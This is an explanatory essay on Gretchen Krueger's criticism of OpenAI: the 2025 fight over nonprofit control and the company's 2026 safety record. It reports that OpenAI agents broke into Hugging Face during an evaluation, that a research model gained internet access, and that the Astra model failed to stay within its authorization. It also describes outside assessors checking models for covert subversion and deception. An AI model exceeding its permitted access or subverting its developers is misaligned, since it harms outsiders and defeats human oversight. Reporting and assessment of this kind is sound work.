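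OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2025 the nonprofit still controlled the for-profit arm that built and sold the models, and the company wanted to end this control. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had since started the rival firm xAI, was suing OpenAI for straying from its founding mission. On 11 April, twelve former employees asked the judge for permission to file an amicus brief, in which people who are not parties to a lawsuit offer the court information or argument. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists all twelve, including Krueger, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton. Most of them had worked on safety, alignment or policy.

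They argued that if the nonprofit lost control, it could no longer oversee the AI that the company was developing, which would "fundamentally violate" its mission, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). They also said that while they worked there, executives had repeatedly told staff that the structure was crucial to the mission, and many people had joined because of it. Restructuring would therefore betray the employees and donors who had relied on those commitments, according to MLex's summary in *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

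OpenAI answered that, to raise money, it needed to end the nonprofit's control. A $40 billion funding round depended on completing the change by the end of the year. The nonprofit would keep a stake in the company, and that stake would gain value as the company grew and pay for charitable work. "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", the company said. This did not answer the objection, because a nonprofit can survive and grow rich without any say over which models a company builds or releases.

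Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working at Anthropic, went much further than the other eleven. In an attached declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. He also called OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. Markov told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. Nothing in Goldman's report suggests that Krueger endorsed his declaration.

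Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she had to resolve. She was then considering motions to dismiss the suit. In deciding such motions, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they amount to a legal claim, so former employees' memories of meetings and promises were of little use to her. She had earlier accepted a brief from the advocacy group Encode, probably because it concerned a request to halt the restructuring while the case continued, and judges consider the public interest when deciding such requests. Her refusal did not settle whether the former employees were right about OpenAI. Musk's suit went ahead without their brief, and Reuters reported that a jury trial was due to begin in spring 2026.

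### The letter to the attorneys general

On 23 April 2025, Krueger signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They were a better audience for the argument than the court because OpenAI needed their approval. OpenAI had incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware, and California's attorney general makes sure that charities in the state use their assets for their stated purposes.

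Goldman (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that more than 30 people signed the letter, nine of them former OpenAI employees. Five of the nine, including Krueger, had also joined the amicus brief. The signatories asked the attorneys general to halt the restructuring, demand transparency from the company and make sure the nonprofit kept control. They warned that if the nonprofit lost control, the attorneys general would lose their power to protect the public, which the nonprofit existed to benefit.

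Two weeks earlier, another coalition, made up of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups, had written to the state's attorney general. It focused on getting the nonprofit a fair price for what it gave up. Krueger's group thought no price would be enough, because the nonprofit's purpose was to oversee the development of AGI.

In her thread, Krueger had warned against dividing people who raise different concerns about AI. Some of those people signed this letter together, including Geoffrey Hinton and Kokotajlo, who both fear a catastrophe, and Margaret Mitchell, whose field is AI ethics. They could agree because both groups care who controls OpenAI.

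OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would be "strengthened" and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. It compared this to Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". Some of the former employees who signed the amicus brief did work there, but the letter's organisers pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter did.

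In May 2025 the company changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. When it completed the restructuring in October, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. The letter's signatories got their main demand, at least formally. It is impossible to tell how much their letter contributed, because several groups had been pressing the same officials.

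### Krueger's present work

Krueger is now an independent researcher affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and a volunteer at Evitable, which AI professor David Krueger founded in 2025. Evitable supports an indefinite international moratorium on AI development. It says it aims to organise the public and "put an end to the reckless race to develop superintelligence".

According to her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, Gretchen Krueger "has long challenged the assumption that A(G)I is inevitable" and now focuses on supporting people who resist the race to develop ever more powerful AI and to drive its adoption throughout society. The profile does not mention a moratorium, and volunteers do not necessarily share every position of the organisation they help.

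This differs from the thread, in which Krueger asked for better processes at a company whose work she partly admired. One of the projects she praised in 2024 was expanding access to OpenAI's models. She may have meant access for researchers, which would fit with resisting wider adoption, or she may have changed her mind. Goldman's two 2025 articles do not show which, as they name Krueger only among the signatories and quote no posts from @GretchenMarina.

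### OpenAI's care with its own technology

By December 2026, OpenAI had done many things related to the items Krueger listed in her thread. No source shows that the thread caused any of them, and most had a more immediate cause.

Krueger had asked for more care in how "we use our own technology". In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR described in an investigation published that August. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It did so because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its November post "Managing frontier AI risk".

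At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the launch of a version of its Astra model. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for "staying within scope and authorization", meaning it did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

The cancellation is better evidence of care than the pause, because OpenAI found Astra's fault in its own tests before the launch, whereas it stopped training after something had gone wrong. Both decisions delayed the company in a competitive market.

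The incidents also tested OpenAI's documentation, another item on Krueger's list. The company was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). So it had kept extensive logs, as the 2020 report had recommended, but its need to search so many of them afterwards suggests that it had not watched its agents closely enough at the time.

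### Outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this |
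| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

This resembles the third-party auditing that Krueger and her co-authors proposed in 2020. Apollo's assignment consists of four verifiable claims. One, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use".

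Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before answering. They can also see selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs, and can ask for more, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI pays for the computing power and must approve the people Transluce sends.

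OpenAI can read the report in advance and ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. According to its announcement, it can also ask to delay publication. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the 2026 incidents that most alarmed people happened during testing, before the models' public release. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the nonprofit that Krueger and others had fought to keep in charge will see evidence withheld from the public.

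Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers when redactions have weakened its conclusions, a right that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Meta-transparency can't replace the missing evidence, but it should keep readers from mistaking a heavily redacted report for a full one.

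Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, its assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well keep a worried employee quiet. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

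OpenAI said in its defence that nobody had yet set standards for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible organisations without being forced to, but thought it was retreating from Altman's pledge. He noted that the company presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention the pledge.

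By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training", which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion. None of the four had yet published findings from the programme, so its value as a check on OpenAI was still unknown.

OpenAI was much less open about a dispute with its own staff. News emerged in early October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. According to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, objected that the company had not explained what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. He still did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, which was consistent with his position on the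 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. But outsiders did not know what the three had disclosed, so they could not tell whether OpenAI had dismissed them for leaking secrets or to silence a warning.

### Rights and ethics

Krueger had also asked for mitigations where AI affects people's rights. In June 2026, Sarah Yager became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead. The company had approached her shortly after it signed a February contract to supply AI for classified work at the US Department of War.

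Yager's remit is narrower than her title suggests, because she concentrates on military uses. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) reported that she had hesitated to take the job in case it was a branding exercise. She brought in international experts to test how the models responded to high-stakes military prompts, and engineers then adjusted the models, partly to make them respond appropriately on the laws of war. Yager said that nobody at the company had done this before. If so, she had some influence on the product, but the account is her own and does not show how much the models improved. It also does not cover discrimination or privacy, the issues that most people affected by a commercial chatbot would probably worry about.

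OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left that year. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist and had joined less than a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, had announced his departure in July. Gizmodo joked about the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders.

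The departures do not prove that OpenAI cared less about ethics. Tom's Guide found no evidence that a shared disagreement lay behind them, and noted that the company was moving safety work closer to the people who build the models. This can help because a separate team often gets involved only after the important decisions have been made. But safety researchers may also find it harder to oppose a launch.

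### Robinson's essay and Krueger's thread

In October 2026, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay about quitting OpenAI's safety team, where he had led transparency work. According to ifanr, he had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve model releases. In 2024, Krueger had listed the development of that framework among the valuable work continuing at OpenAI.

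Robinson criticised OpenAI's method as well as how the company carried it out. Bot Mutiny quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, "which it calls 'iterative deployment'", and that this "guarantees periodic failures". He thought this had become too dangerous because failures grow as systems become more capable, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster.

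OpenAI could reply that it also learns things from deployment that planning could not have revealed, which was its original argument for releasing GPT-2 in stages. That argument is weaker when a failure harms outsiders who never agreed to take part, as happened at Hugging Face.

Krueger and Robinson both thought OpenAI's problems came from how the company worked and could not be fixed by correcting a single decision. Krueger listed decision-making processes, documentation and policy enforcement, while Robinson wrote about staffing and culture. He wrote that he had "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely" or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down, and that he and his colleagues had been too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, let alone make them. Both spoke well of the people they had worked with, and Constantin quotes Robinson calling them smart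 and hard-working.

Unlike Krueger, Robinson named an incident, explained why the company's method would produce more of them, and pointed to industries it could learn from. He had more room in an essay than she had in a series of posts, and he could cite public incidents that had no equivalent in May 2024. Krueger's list was broader, however. It included inequality and the environment, whereas press accounts of Robinson's essay concentrate on the danger from increasingly capable systems.

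Krueger and Robinson also differed over the remedy. Krueger wrote that "we need to do more", which left the work to OpenAI or the industry. Robinson concluded that "stronger incentives for safety" had to come from outside the company. Krueger had already moved in that direction by signing the 2025 letter. Robinson did not think new laws would be enough, because he wanted the debate to reach the culture inside the companies. The headline *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) therefore gives only part of Robinson's argument.

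Some readers online were suspicious of Robinson's motives. ifanr quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and had sold. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. His finances might explain why he could afford to leave, but they don't affect whether OpenAI employs anyone with experience running a nuclear reactor.

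OpenAI answered Robinson directly, which it had not done when reporters asked about Krueger's thread. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down, and that it was strengthening security, improving monitoring and expanding its work with outside evaluators. The statement, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, does not address Robinson's point about experience, which OpenAI could have refuted by naming one suitable employee.
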